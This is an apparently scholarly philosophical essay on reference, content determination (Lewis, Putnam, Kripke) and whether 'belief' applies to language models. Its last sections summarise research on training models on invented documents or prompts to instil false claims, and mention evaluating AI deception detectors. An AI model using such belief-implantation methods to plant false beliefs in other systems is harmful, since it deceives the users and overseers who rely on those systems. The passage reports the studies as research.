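In later work with Michael Bishop, Stich criticized premise 5. They noticed that philosophers often choose a theory of reference, use it to work out whether some word refers, and then draw a conclusion about what exists. They called this strategy the flight to reference. Its last step relies on a principle like premise 5, which looks too obvious to need defending.

Bishop and Stich agreed that premise 5 is obvious if "refers" means reference. But each side in this debate substitutes a particular relation for reference. If "refers" stands for Lewis's relation, the premise becomes "something is a belief if and only if it fits folk psychology closely enough", which Lycan would reject. If it stands for Lycan's relation, the premise becomes "something is a belief if and only if the causal history of the word 'belief' leads back to it", which an eliminativist who follows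 Lewis on reference would reject. Neither version is obvious, and since the two relations pick out different things, at least one version is false.

Some philosophers think that there is nothing more to reference than principles like premise 5. They can use the premise without defending it, but it won't help them, because they must find out whether there are beliefs before they can find out whether "belief" refers to anything.

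Cohnitz replied that a philosopher who has good grounds for a theory of reference doesn't need separate grounds for premise 5, because a correct theory of reference implies it. Defending such a theory doesn't require assuming what is in dispute about beliefs, since we can judge the theory by how well it handles other words. Bishop objected that we would then need to know already, for most words, whether the things they name exist, and by some method that does not involve reference. Cohnitz accepted this. A theory that worked for the easy cases could still help us with the few hard ones, which are the ones that interest philosophers.

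He is right that nothing is wrong with such arguments in principle. But in practice, the easy cases may not decide between the theories we have, because Lewis and Lycan can agree about "planet" and "tiger". They differ over terms of badly mistaken theories, and if Papineau is right about caloric and electricity, scientists' decisions about those terms follow no rule that a theory of reference could capture.

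### The Gödel case in America and China

Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich raised a further doubt about the evidence for theories of reference. In 2004 they published an experiment in which American and Chinese students read stories modelled on Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt. The students had to say whether a speaker who used the name was talking about the man who really proved the theorem or the man who took the credit. The Americans were more likely to choose the man who took the credit, as Kripke did. The Chinese students tended to choose the man who proved the theorem, which is the descriptivist answer.

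Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, reports Machery and his colleagues' argument that nobody is yet entitled to assume a particular theory of reference. Philosophers usually defend such a theory by appealing to their own intuitions and those of a few colleagues. If intuitions vary between cultures, philosophers can't assume that everyone shares theirs, and it is implausible that Western philosophers happen to have the reliable ones. On this view, every argument that relies on a particular theory of reference fails, including the argument for eliminativism. Lycan's argument against eliminativism would fail for the same reason.

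Critics questioned whether the experiment had measured the right thing. Genoveva Martí objected that it asked people for their opinions about how names refer, when what matters is how they use names. Max Deutsch pointed out that "talking about" might mean the person the speaker has in mind, who can differ from the person the name refers to. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood thought some students might have answered from the speaker's point of view, and others from that of the narrator, who knows about the fraud. Barry Lam tested Cantonese speakers in their own language and doubted they were descriptivists. Each criticism led to a reply or a new experiment. Pinder concludes that the evidence for a cultural difference has held up reasonably well, but that philosophers still disagree about what it means for their methods.

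The experiment probably matters less for "belief" than for "Gödel", because its stories concern people's names, and an account of names need not apply to mental words. The groups also differed only in tendency, and people within each group disagreed. Lewis thought that a community could have a convention on which a name refers to whoever did the famous deed. If some speakers follow such a convention, their answers and Kripke's could both be correct, each about the speaker's own use of names. The experiment is a problem mainly for philosophers who think that one theory must be true of every name in every community.

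Pinder finds it odd that Churchland's conclusion should depend on any of this. Churchland was making a claim about how human minds work, and we can't learn that from surveys about Gödel. Pinder proposes that we read Churchland as offering an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose everyday concept with a more precise one for theoretical purposes. Explications aren't true or false, but some are better than others. A good one is precise, useful and similar to the old concept in the respects that matter. In 2006, for instance, the International Astronomical Union replaced the old concept of a planet, which amounted to a list of nine, with a definition that eight of the nine satisfied. Churchland could similarly stipulate that "belief" will refer to whatever comes near enough to fitting the laws of folk psychology, without claiming that this is what the word has always referred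 to.

This means the argument no longer depends on surveys, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. "There are no beliefs" would now mean that nothing fits the concept Churchland recommends, and someone who prefers a less demanding concept could agree with him about the brain and keep talking about beliefs. The comparison with planets also suggests a reason to prefer the less demanding concept. Astronomers could accept a definition that excluded Pluto, but they would have reconsidered one that excluded all nine planets.

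## What fixes the content of a belief and how determinate it is

Suppose Ben has a belief as he switches on the kettle. We still haven't explained why it is about water rather than gin. All beliefs combine with desires to produce action, so this part of their role can't distinguish one belief from another. Lewis needed a further account of what gives each belief its content.

### Interpreting Karl

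Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks us to imagine getting to know a man called Karl with nothing to go on but physics. We have complete data, P, about how every part of Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. From P we have to work out three things:

- Ao: Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language.
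- Ak: Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in his language.
- M: what the sentences of his language mean, and above all the conditions under which they are true.

Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, not how we might find out what he believes, though nobody could actually work that out from those facts. He assumed that two physically identical Karls would have the same beliefs, desires and meanings. If the physical facts leave open some question about what Karl believes, the answer is indeterminate. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system's beliefs, desires and meanings are those that the best overall interpretation assigns to it.

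The principles of folk psychology determine which interpretation is best. One of them is charity. On a crude version, we assume, as far as possible, that Karl agrees with us. Lewis preferred a version that allows for understandable mistakes Karl may have made because his evidence was different from ours. There should be one method of learning from experience that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. There should also be one set of basic values that produces roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The match is only rough because Karl's upbringing may have made him quick to generalise, or given him a taste for raw eel.

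Another principle is rationalization, which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, whatever he does should have the highest expected utility of the actions open to him at the time. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values he places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely he thinks that outcome is. "What he does" here means how his body moves. P includes the path of his fingers across a piece of paper, but not the fact that he is signing a cheque.

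Lewis's other four principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truly and expect each other to. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. What he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes. Finally, Ao and Ak should match when M is used to translate between them. Davidson had proposed working out beliefs and meanings together, starting from the sentences a speaker accepts. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, then use them to determine what his sentences mean.

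### Soup or mud

Behaviour alone can't settle the content of beliefs and desires. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, explains why with an example based on one of Lewis's. Mary orders mushroom soup. We would normally say that she wants mushroom soup and thinks that ordering it will get her some. But perhaps she wants a saucer of mud and thinks that ordering mushroom soup will get her one.

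Some made-up numbers show that both explanations make her equally rational:

| | Mary wants soup | Mary wants mud |
|---|---|---|
| Value she places on getting soup | 10 | −10 |
| Value she places on getting mud | −10 | 10 |
| How likely she thinks it is that ordering will bring soup | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How likely she thinks it is that ordering will bring mud | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of ordering | 9 − 1 = 8 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

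If saying nothing gets her neither soup nor mud and is worth 0, she should order in both cases. We have swapped soup and mud in both her desires and her beliefs, so the changes cancel out. As long as we make the swap everywhere, nothing else she does will be evidence against it.

But when the waiter brings the soup, Mary can see it. Folk psychology includes principles about what causes beliefs, as well as what beliefs cause. One of these principles is that people constantly form mostly true beliefs about what is in front of them. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a bowl of soup will normally come to believe that it is soup. If Mary had wanted mud, she would now be disappointed. Instead she picks up her spoon, which suggests that she wanted soup.

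This still leaves strange possibilities. Schwarz suggests that Mary may have wanted soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and may believe she has it. Nothing she sees could show her she is wrong. If she insists that she wanted ordinary mushroom soup, perhaps she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" means soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking.

Charity seems to rule this out, since we wouldn't form such a belief on Mary's evidence. But charity compares her beliefs with ours, so it can't explain without circularity what gives our own beliefs their content, which Lewis also wanted to explain. Schwarz proposes replacing the comparison with a list of particular principles, such as that people have no basic desire for mud. This avoids the circularity, but the list would be long, and it would be more satisfying to know what its entries have in common.

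### Giving every word a new referent

Putnam raised a similar problem about words. Lewis's method of defining new words doesn't explain how the old ones refer, but one could try to explain this by extending the method to the whole language at once. On this view, which Lewis called global descriptivism, our total theory is everything we hold true, and all our words refer to whatever makes that theory true.

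Swapping the kettle with the Eiffel Tower left most words alone, but we can also change what every word refers to. Imagine a world that contains only Ben, a kettle and a cup. Ben is holding the cup, and only the kettle contains water. The language has three names, two predicates and one word for a relation:

| Word | What it ordinarily applies to | What it applies to now |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben" | Ben | the kettle |
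| "the kettle" | the kettle | the cup |
| "the cup" | the cup | Ben |
| "is a person" | Ben | the kettle |
| "contains water" | the kettle | the cup |
| "is holding" | Ben and the cup, in that order | the kettle and Ben, in that order |

Every word now applies to something different, but no sentence has changed its truth value:

- "The kettle contains water" is still true, because "the kettle" names the cup and "contains water" applies to the cup.
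- "The cup contains water" is still false, because "the cup" names Ben and "contains water" doesn't apply to him.
- "Ben is holding the cup" is still true, because "is holding" applies to the kettle and Ben in that order.
- "Something contains water" is still true and "Everything contains water" is still false, because "contains water" still applies to exactly one of the three things.

As with the Eiffel Tower, the changes to names and predicates cancel out, and the same goes for any one-to-one reshuffle p of the objects in a world. But a reshuffle only preserves each sentence's truth value. Putnam wanted to show something stronger, that a theory which passed every test we could ever give it could not be false. For this he needed interpretations that make false sentences true, which are also easy to find. Suppose the speakers in our small world wrongly think that the cup contains water and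 the kettle doesn't. If we let "contains water" apply to the cup and nothing else, they are right. Lewis said more generally that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are theories that contradict themselves and theories that require more things than the world contains.

If global descriptivism were the whole truth about reference, a consistent theory could be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something else must help to fix reference. He also complained that Putnam had kept the meanings of the logical words fixed without saying how they got those meanings.

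### Is every constraint just more theory?

We might add a causal constraint, so that "Ben" can refer only to something that caused us to use the name. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. The constraint adds another sentence to our total theory, such as "Ben caused our use of the name 'Ben'", and we can make that sentence true by reinterpreting "caused" as well. If "Ben" refers to the kettle, we only need "caused" to apply to the kettle and our use of the name.

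Lewis answered that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires "Ben" to refer to something that really did cause our use of the name. The kettle didn't cause it. Finding an interpretation that makes a sentence about causes true isn't enough, just as calling flour "eggs" isn't enough to follow a recipe that needs eggs.

A sceptic can ask how the words in this answer got their reference, and can ask the same about any further answer. Lewis accepted that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. But an account of reference can be true even if it can't convince someone who doubts that its words refer to anything. Its words may refer because of the constraint it describes.

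Lewis thought Putnam's reply was tempting because we assume that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to use our words according to it. If that were so, any constraint on reference would depend on something we say or think, which would itself need interpreting. He concluded that what we say and think doesn't even settle how reference is determined.

Stalnaker finds this answer wholly persuasive, because any theory of how language relates to the world has to use language, so Lewis's theory can't be singled out for doing so. Lewis later claimed less for it. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride 2019) reports that the philosopher Barry Taylor convinced him in 1989 that he hadn't refuted Putnam. Two years later Lewis wrote to a friend that he would have liked a win but would happily settle for a draw. A draw let him keep thinking that an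 interpretation of English on which "cat" refers to cherries is incorrect.

### Plus and quus

Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, presented another argument that the facts about a person leave it open what he means. He had found it in the work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and he didn't claim to accept it himself. Suppose that Ben has never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks him for 68 plus 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic says that, if Ben wants to use "plus" as he always has, he should have answered 5, because until now he has meant quus:

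x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Ben's earlier answers fit both functions. He can't reply that he was following a rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, because the sceptic will say that by "counting" Ben meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

Kripke had two main objections to the obvious reply that Ben meant plus because he would have said 125 if anyone had asked him. Ben can give only finitely many answers, since some numbers are so long that he would die before he had heard them. He is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. It doesn't help to say that he meant the function he would compute if he made no mistakes, because we can't tell which answers are mistakes until we know which function he meant. So it doesn't help either that Lewis's P includes everything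 Karl would have done in other circumstances.

Kripke considered whether a machine could settle which function Ben meant. Suppose Ben says he meant the function his adding machine computes. If he means the machine's program, written out on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret the program just as he reinterpreted "counting". If he means the machine itself, it is a finite object, so it accepts only finitely many numbers, and infinitely many functions agree with its answers for those numbers.

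The machine can also break down. If its wires melt or its gears slip, it may give answers that we call wrong. But a machine that seems to add badly might be computing some other function perfectly. We usually settle this by asking what the designer intended, but then the designer's intention, and not the machine alone, determines which function the machine computes. The sceptic can ask the same question about the designer's intention that he asked about Ben's.

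Lewis described a way of recognising faults without asking the designer, although he wasn't discussing Kripke's problem. In his postscripts to the paper about Karl, he considered a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain physical state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what the state does. If the state did something else in one defective calculator, we would still say that the calculator had that number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally. Similarly, we can count Ben's forgetting to carry as a mistake because people don't generally do that.

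This works only for faults that most members of a kind don't share. If every 58C overheated and gave the answer 5 for the same large numbers, comparing them wouldn't show whether the model was bad at adding or good at computing something like quus. Similarly, comparing Ben with other people doesn't help with numbers that are too long for anyone to add.

### Favouring natural properties

Lewis thought the missing constraint was naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things. All silver things have more in common than all metal things, which have more in common than all green things. Grue things have even less in common, where "grue" means something like green until a certain date and blue afterwards. The members of most classes have far less in common than that. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language best combines making what people say true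 with giving their words natural referents.

A description can outweigh naturalness. Lewis mentioned the object that consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Anyone can refer to this object by describing it, as he did. It is at a disadvantage only when we haven't done anything to single it out.

Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. A definition of "cat" would be enormously long, but a definition covering a random assortment of objects would be much longer.

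This helps with the reshuffled words. After the reshuffle, "contains water" applies to whatever p substitutes for something that contains water. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, observes that if the shortest definition of the ordinary property has n symbols, the only definition we know for the new one will have at least n + 1, because it must also mention p. Similarly, the definition of quus needs a clause that the definition of plus doesn't, and soup that turns into a kangaroo is a less natural kind than soup.

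Kripke had already objected to the idea that Ben must have meant plus because it is simpler. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses, he said, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Lewis's interpretationism provides an answer. For Lewis, for Ben to mean plus is for the best interpretation of him to assign him that meaning. Naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best, so it helps determine what Ben meant rather than serving as evidence of some further fact.

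Williams argues that Lewis had a good reason to count naturalness, apart from wanting to avoid Putnam's conclusion. Lewis held that the laws of nature are whatever laws the best theory of the world contains, and that the best theory combines simplicity with informativeness. But any theory can be stated simply if we invent the right word. We could define "F" to mean "is such that the whole of physics is true" and then state the whole of physics as "Something is F". Lewis therefore required scientists' theories to be stated in terms of natural properties before we compare how simple they are. If we judge interpretations of a language as we judge other theories, the same requirement favours natural referents.

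### Words or thoughts?

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis applied this constraint to words or only to thoughts. Schwarz argues that he applied it only to thoughts. On Lewis's theory of language, sentences get their meaning from conventions, which consist partly of what people believe and expect of one another. Naturalness helps fix the contents of those beliefs and expectations, so it affects words only indirectly. On this reading, Lewis defended global descriptivism with a naturalness constraint because it was the best reply on Putnam's own terms. Lewis did say at the outset that it would be better to start with attitudes and go on to language.

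Schwarz gives an example of why it matters whether naturalness affects the meanings of words directly or only through thought. Suppose people introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness affected the meanings of words directly, "poiu" might apply only to members of the administration, a much more natural class, and nobody would know. If it affects them only through thought, the word means whatever people use it to communicate.

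Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply with evidence from Lewis's letters. In 1988 he described his view as "inegalitarian-descriptivist", which they take to mean global descriptivism with some properties favoured over others. In 2001 he wrote that thought or language can have fairly determinate content only if there is "reference magnetism", the idea that natural properties are favoured as referents. They also point out that Lewis's conventions concern whole sentences. In his earlier work he had doubted that these conventions determine what individual words refer to, so he needed something else to determine it.

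In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz (2019) answers that Lewis could have written all of this while thinking that naturalness affects words by way of thought. He adds that global descriptivism can't simply fill the gap, because it is also a theory of what whole sentences mean and competes with the theory based on conventions. But he points to a footnote that counts against his own reading, in a 1993 paper where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought" and cited his reply to Putnam.

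Lewis probably did think that naturalness helps determine what words refer to, since he said so repeatedly. He is much less likely to have given up his theory of conventions for global descriptivism. He could have let conventions settle what sentences mean and used naturalness to choose between assignments of reference that fit those meanings equally well. Schwarz agrees that this view is coherent but sees no need for it. But the example of the world with three objects suggests that we do need it if we want there to be a fact about whether "the kettle" names the kettle. The dispute matters less for Ben's belief about the kettle, because all sides agree that Lewis used naturalness to fix the content of beliefs.

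### When numbers are simpler than kettles

Naturalness can also select the wrong interpretation. Williams argues that, on global descriptivism, people's words could turn out to refer to numbers:

1. Suppose that everything people find too obvious to question could be true in a world with only finitely many things.
2. A standard theorem of logic then guarantees an interpretation that makes all of it true and on which every name refers to a number.
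3. We can specify this interpretation by listing the numbers that each predicate applies to. The list would be very long, but its length doesn't depend on what the world is made of.
4. The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on this, because we have to define "kettle" in terms of fundamental physics. If quarks consisted of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still, the definition would get longer with each layer.
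5. In a world with enough layers, the interpretation about numbers is therefore simpler than the ordinary one. Since both make everything obvious true, people's words refer to numbers rather than to kettles.

The people in such a world could live exactly as we do. We don't know how many layers our own world has, so we couldn't rule out that our words refer to numbers. This is worse than indeterminacy, because naturalness would select a definite interpretation that is plainly wrong.

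Williams directs this argument at global descriptivism and leaves open whether it also works against Lewis's theory of conventions. Schwarz thinks that Lewis's account of thought rules out interpreting Ben's beliefs as being about numbers before naturalness is even considered. Seeing kettles causes Ben's beliefs about them, and those beliefs make him walk across the kitchen, whereas nobody sees the number 12 or walks over to it. Schwarz seems right about this. Extra layers of definition are also less of a problem when the choice is between soup and soup that turns into a kangaroo, because they make both definitions longer. A defender of Lewis could avoid the problem altogether by allowing some larger-scale properties to be perfectly natural, but Lewis thought that only properties from fundamental physics were.

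A different worry is why naturalness should have anything to do with reference. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, points out that the ancient Romans knew nothing about charge, yet on Lewis's view what their words referred to depended on how the referents were related to charge and other fundamental properties. We could also imagine a rival theory that favours the reshuffled counterparts of natural properties and so assigns different referents, and we would like to know what makes it wrong.

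Lewis can say that his theory gives the right results and needs no other defence. It fits some of what we say about the history of science. When physicists discovered that whether two events are simultaneous depends on how an observer is moving, they concluded that people had been wrong about simultaneity. They could have found some complicated relation that made the old beliefs true, but nobody thinks people had been talking about that relation. This is some evidence that we favour interesting referents over those that make more of our beliefs true, but it doesn't show that the interesting ones are those with the shortest definitions in physics.

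Ori Simchen objects in *Semantics, Metasemantics, Aboutness* (2017) that theories like Lewis's can't secure reference to particular things, even with the help of naturalness. Two kettles from the same factory are equally natural, so naturalness doesn't directly favour either as the one Ben is thinking about. It can still help indirectly, because if we swap the kettles in our interpretation of Ben, we also have to adjust the properties he attributes to them, and the adjusted properties will usually be less natural. But if the kettles had exactly matching properties and surroundings, no adjustment would be needed. It would then be hard to say why Ben was thinking about one kettle rather than the other, except that it was the one he saw.

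### Causes instead of naturalness

Devitt thought that causes should play the role in fixing reference that Lewis gave to naturalness. On his view, a word can refer only to something that plays a suitable part in causing people to use it. If we apply the same idea to thought, Ben's belief is about his kettle because his kettle, not the identical one next door, caused it. A causal constraint also excludes the reshuffled interpretation of our small world, without ranking properties.

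Lewis's account of thought already relies on causes, since it requires people's beliefs to fit what they perceive. But he and a causal theorist may want different things from an account of content. Lewis discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If Pierre had heard of Bristol under that name instead, with nothing inside him different, we would say he believed that Bristol was pretty. Lewis wanted the kind of content that explains behaviour, and in both cases that content is that the city Pierre has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. A causal theorist is more interested in the content that differs. Lewis and the causal theorist are answering different questions, so their disagreement about Pierre doesn't make what he believes indeterminate.

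Each constraint excludes some interpretations and leaves others:

| Constraint | What it excludes | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| People act rationally | beliefs and desires that give no reason for what someone does | whether Mary wants soup or mud |
| People mostly believe what they see | a desire for mud | whether Mary wants soup or soup that turns into a kangaroo |
| Others are much like us | most bizarre beliefs and desires | what gives our own beliefs their content |
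| Natural contents are better | quus, and reshuffled referents | choices between equally natural candidates |
| Content depends on causes | referents with no causal connection to the thinker | whether Ben means plus or quus, and which of a thing's many kinds he has in mind |

A causal constraint doesn't settle the choice between plus and quus, because numbers don't cause anything and so neither function has a better causal connection with Ben. It also brings back the qua problem, since whatever caused Ben's belief was at once a kettle, a metal object and a container. Naturalness may help with both problems, but it is less help with the American philosopher W. V. Quine's question of what makes a word refer to rabbits rather than to rabbit parts that are still attached. Lewis conceded that such parts seem hardly less natural than rabbits, if at all. Adding a causal constraint might not settle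 the matter either, because rabbits and their attached parts turn up in the same places and cause the same sightings.

Lewis never expected to remove all indeterminacy. He thought it was vague how to balance naturalness against making people's beliefs true. He also allowed that several interpretations of Karl might be equally good, or that it might be unclear which kind of creature to interpret him as. In such cases, Lewis suggested, we could attribute to Karl either only the beliefs that all the best interpretations assign him or every belief that any of them assigns. For example, it may be indeterminate whether the object of Ben's belief includes the kettle's flex. But if all the best interpretations assign him the belief that there is water in the kettle, he has that belief under either option.

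## Whether "belief" and "pain" apply to artificial systems

Suppose a kettle has a sensor that passes the water level to a language model running on a chip, and the kettle announces that there is water in it. Lewis defines belief only by what a state does, so the chip doesn't rule out belief. In 1994 he wrote that "maybe there will soon be artificial intelligences" in which states very unlike ours fill the folk-psychological roles, or come near enough. Belief would then be a neural state in humans and an electronic one in these machines.

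Whether the kettle believes anything therefore depends on what its states do, but knowing what they do might not settle the question. They may play only part of the role of belief, and speakers have never decided how much of that role a state must play to count as a belief. Whether a state plays the role also depends on what it typically does in systems of the same kind, and it may be unclear which kind the kettle's language model belongs to.

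### How much of the role is enough?

When Ben sees water in the kettle, he comes to believe that it is there. The belief lasts until he learns otherwise, leads him to infer other things, and makes him say "yes" if anyone asks whether there is water. Because he wants tea, it also makes him press the switch. A kettle with a light that comes on when it is full also has a state that water causes, but hardly anyone would call that state a belief. Many possible machines would have states whose causes and effects are more like those of Ben's belief than the light's are, but still not the same, and on Lewis's view there is no exact point at which such states become beliefs.

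Lewis didn't find this sort of vagueness troubling. If there is no answer to whether you love someone, he thought, you are still definitely in some equivocal state that is hard to describe. Similarly, we might know exactly which parts of the belief role the kettle's states play, and there might still be no answer to whether it has beliefs. The kettle's states would be definite, and we would be undecided only about whether to apply the word "belief" to them.

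*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a language model belief-like. Roughly, the model should have an internal way of marking sentences as true or false that is accurate, coherent (so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it affects the model's output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, which fits Lewis's idea that a word can refer to something that comes near enough to matching its description.

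They accepted that many theories of belief don't require such a representation. Economists find out what people believe by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside it. One tool is a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to detect what information a model's internal activity carries.

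A common objection is that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that this describes what training rewards, not how the model makes its predictions. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a different difficulty. Even if a model represents the world, its representations are beliefs only if truth is the standard for judging them. If Ben's kettle is empty, he is mistaken if he believes it is full, but not if he imagines it full. Lewis's account doesn't mention standards of correctness, but it can explain much of this difference by the causes and effects of the two states. Seeing the empty kettle normally ends Ben's belief but needn't change what he imagines. We can therefore ask whether a model's states respond to evidence as beliefs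 do.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about what to do.

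Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.4. The researchers might tell it to recommend a test if the probability is above one third, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy person, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. The model should say "yes" in all three cases. The bet, for example, is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. If the model's degree of belief were 0.3, the bet would be worth −0.1 points, and the model should say "no" in all three cases.

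The researchers inferred the degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no questions they assumed that:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), where β > 0

Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β were estimated separately for each question. The formula means that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and the test would be too easy to pass.

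For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and often required a higher probability before answering "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent question about costs. In the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

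This is good evidence that capable models have something that guides many different decisions, which is one of the main things a belief does. However, the instructions specified what the models should aim for, whereas Ben's belief works together with his own desire for tea. Smolin and Wilder also examined only the models' outputs, so they didn't identify an internal state that could occupy the role.

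### Looking for the occupant

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to move through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes on the model's internal states to decode its position and whether it had the key, and inferred from its moves how much it valued being in each position. This let them calculate the "belief-action gap", which is how much worse a move was than the best one available, given the decoded beliefs and inferred values. If going left was worth 3 and the model went right, which was worth 1, the gap was 2.

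| Measurement | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe is right about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe gives the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one step out | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After the model reasoned in writing, its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although the probes decoded its position less precisely. This suggests that the states the probes detected were not the main influence on its moves. When the researchers gave the model written reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that reasoning. Editing its internal activity during the reasoning had much less effect on its choice.

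The size of the gap is less reliable because the inferred values did not predict the model's moves very well. They predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves in new positions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves.

In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and moved into it anyway. This resembles the imaginary case in which one state makes Ben say what he believes and another guides what he does. If such splits were common, Lewis might have to say that "belief" is indeterminate between two states in these models, but we can't tell from three examples how common they are. Lewis's definition also doesn't require a belief to be a pattern of activity in a chip, so if the written reasoning carries the information that guides the model's moves, the text could be part of what fills the role of belief.

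*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports more success with editing internal states. The researchers trained a model to make recommendations like an assistant that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then altered the belief they had decoded and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model scored 0.77 on this test, where chance is 0.5. Editing a single place had no effect; they had to edit many positions and layers of the network. In some upper layers they could still decode the belief, but changing it there didn't change the recommendation. A probe can therefore find information that plays no part in producing the output and so lacks the causal role of a belief.

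### Where the beliefs come from

A state that guides decisions could still fail to respond to evidence as a belief should. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that trained models on invented documents treating a false claim as true. The training instilled the claim best when the documents asserted it directly and were consistent with one another. How realistic the documents seemed and how credible their sources were made little difference. People sometimes come to believe things through mere repetition too, but in folk psychology, we expect Ben to trust a plumber more than an anonymous leaflet about his kettle. The states this training produces seem to lack that sensitivity to sources, which is part of the role of belief.

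Beliefs should also last. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared two ways of getting a model to accept a false claim. One was to train a separate model on 10,000 documents about each claim. The other was to train a model to treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as true. The second method worked better than telling an ordinary model the claim, but its model was more likely than the document-trained models to abandon the claim when someone kept challenging it. Abandoning a false claim counts against calling the state a belief only if insistence makes the model give it up as readily as evidence does.

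*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals. A model may also take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If we tell a model that the year is 1950 and it names the prime minister of that time, it may now believe that the year is 1950, or it may only be pretending.

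### Weights, conversations and personas

We also need to know what is supposed to have the beliefs. One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Another is a single conversation, which is the weights applied to a particular text. A third is a persona, a character that the model acquired in training and that appears in many conversations.

The weights can't be what believes that there is water in Ben's kettle, because the model in his neighbour's empty kettle has exactly the same weights. The two models differ in the sensor readings they have received, which are part of the conversation. The weights may still explain why both models treat Paris as the capital of France. In his postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", Lewis made a person's attitudes depend on the person's whole physical state at the time and on the scheme of interpretation for their kind. For a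 language model, that state would include both the weights and the conversation so far.

To measure how much the conversation matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which reasoning came before. Predictions based on a different piece of reasoning still had some success, as we would expect if conversations with the same weights start from similar beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also prefers something close to the conversation, a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. He argues that we talk to this entity and that it has "quasi-beliefs".

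There is some evidence that a model's beliefs can persist across conversations and roles. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained some models to believe that they were worthless and others that they were worthy. The trained belief was detectable in all 30 combinations of model and setting, including when the models were playing other roles. In most of the tests, the "worthless" models were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. Other pairs of negative and positive beliefs affected this less. But some effects, such as lower confidence and giving up on hard problems, followed from negative beliefs of any sort, so part of what the training produced may be more like a mood than a belief.

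### Which kind does the kettle belong to?

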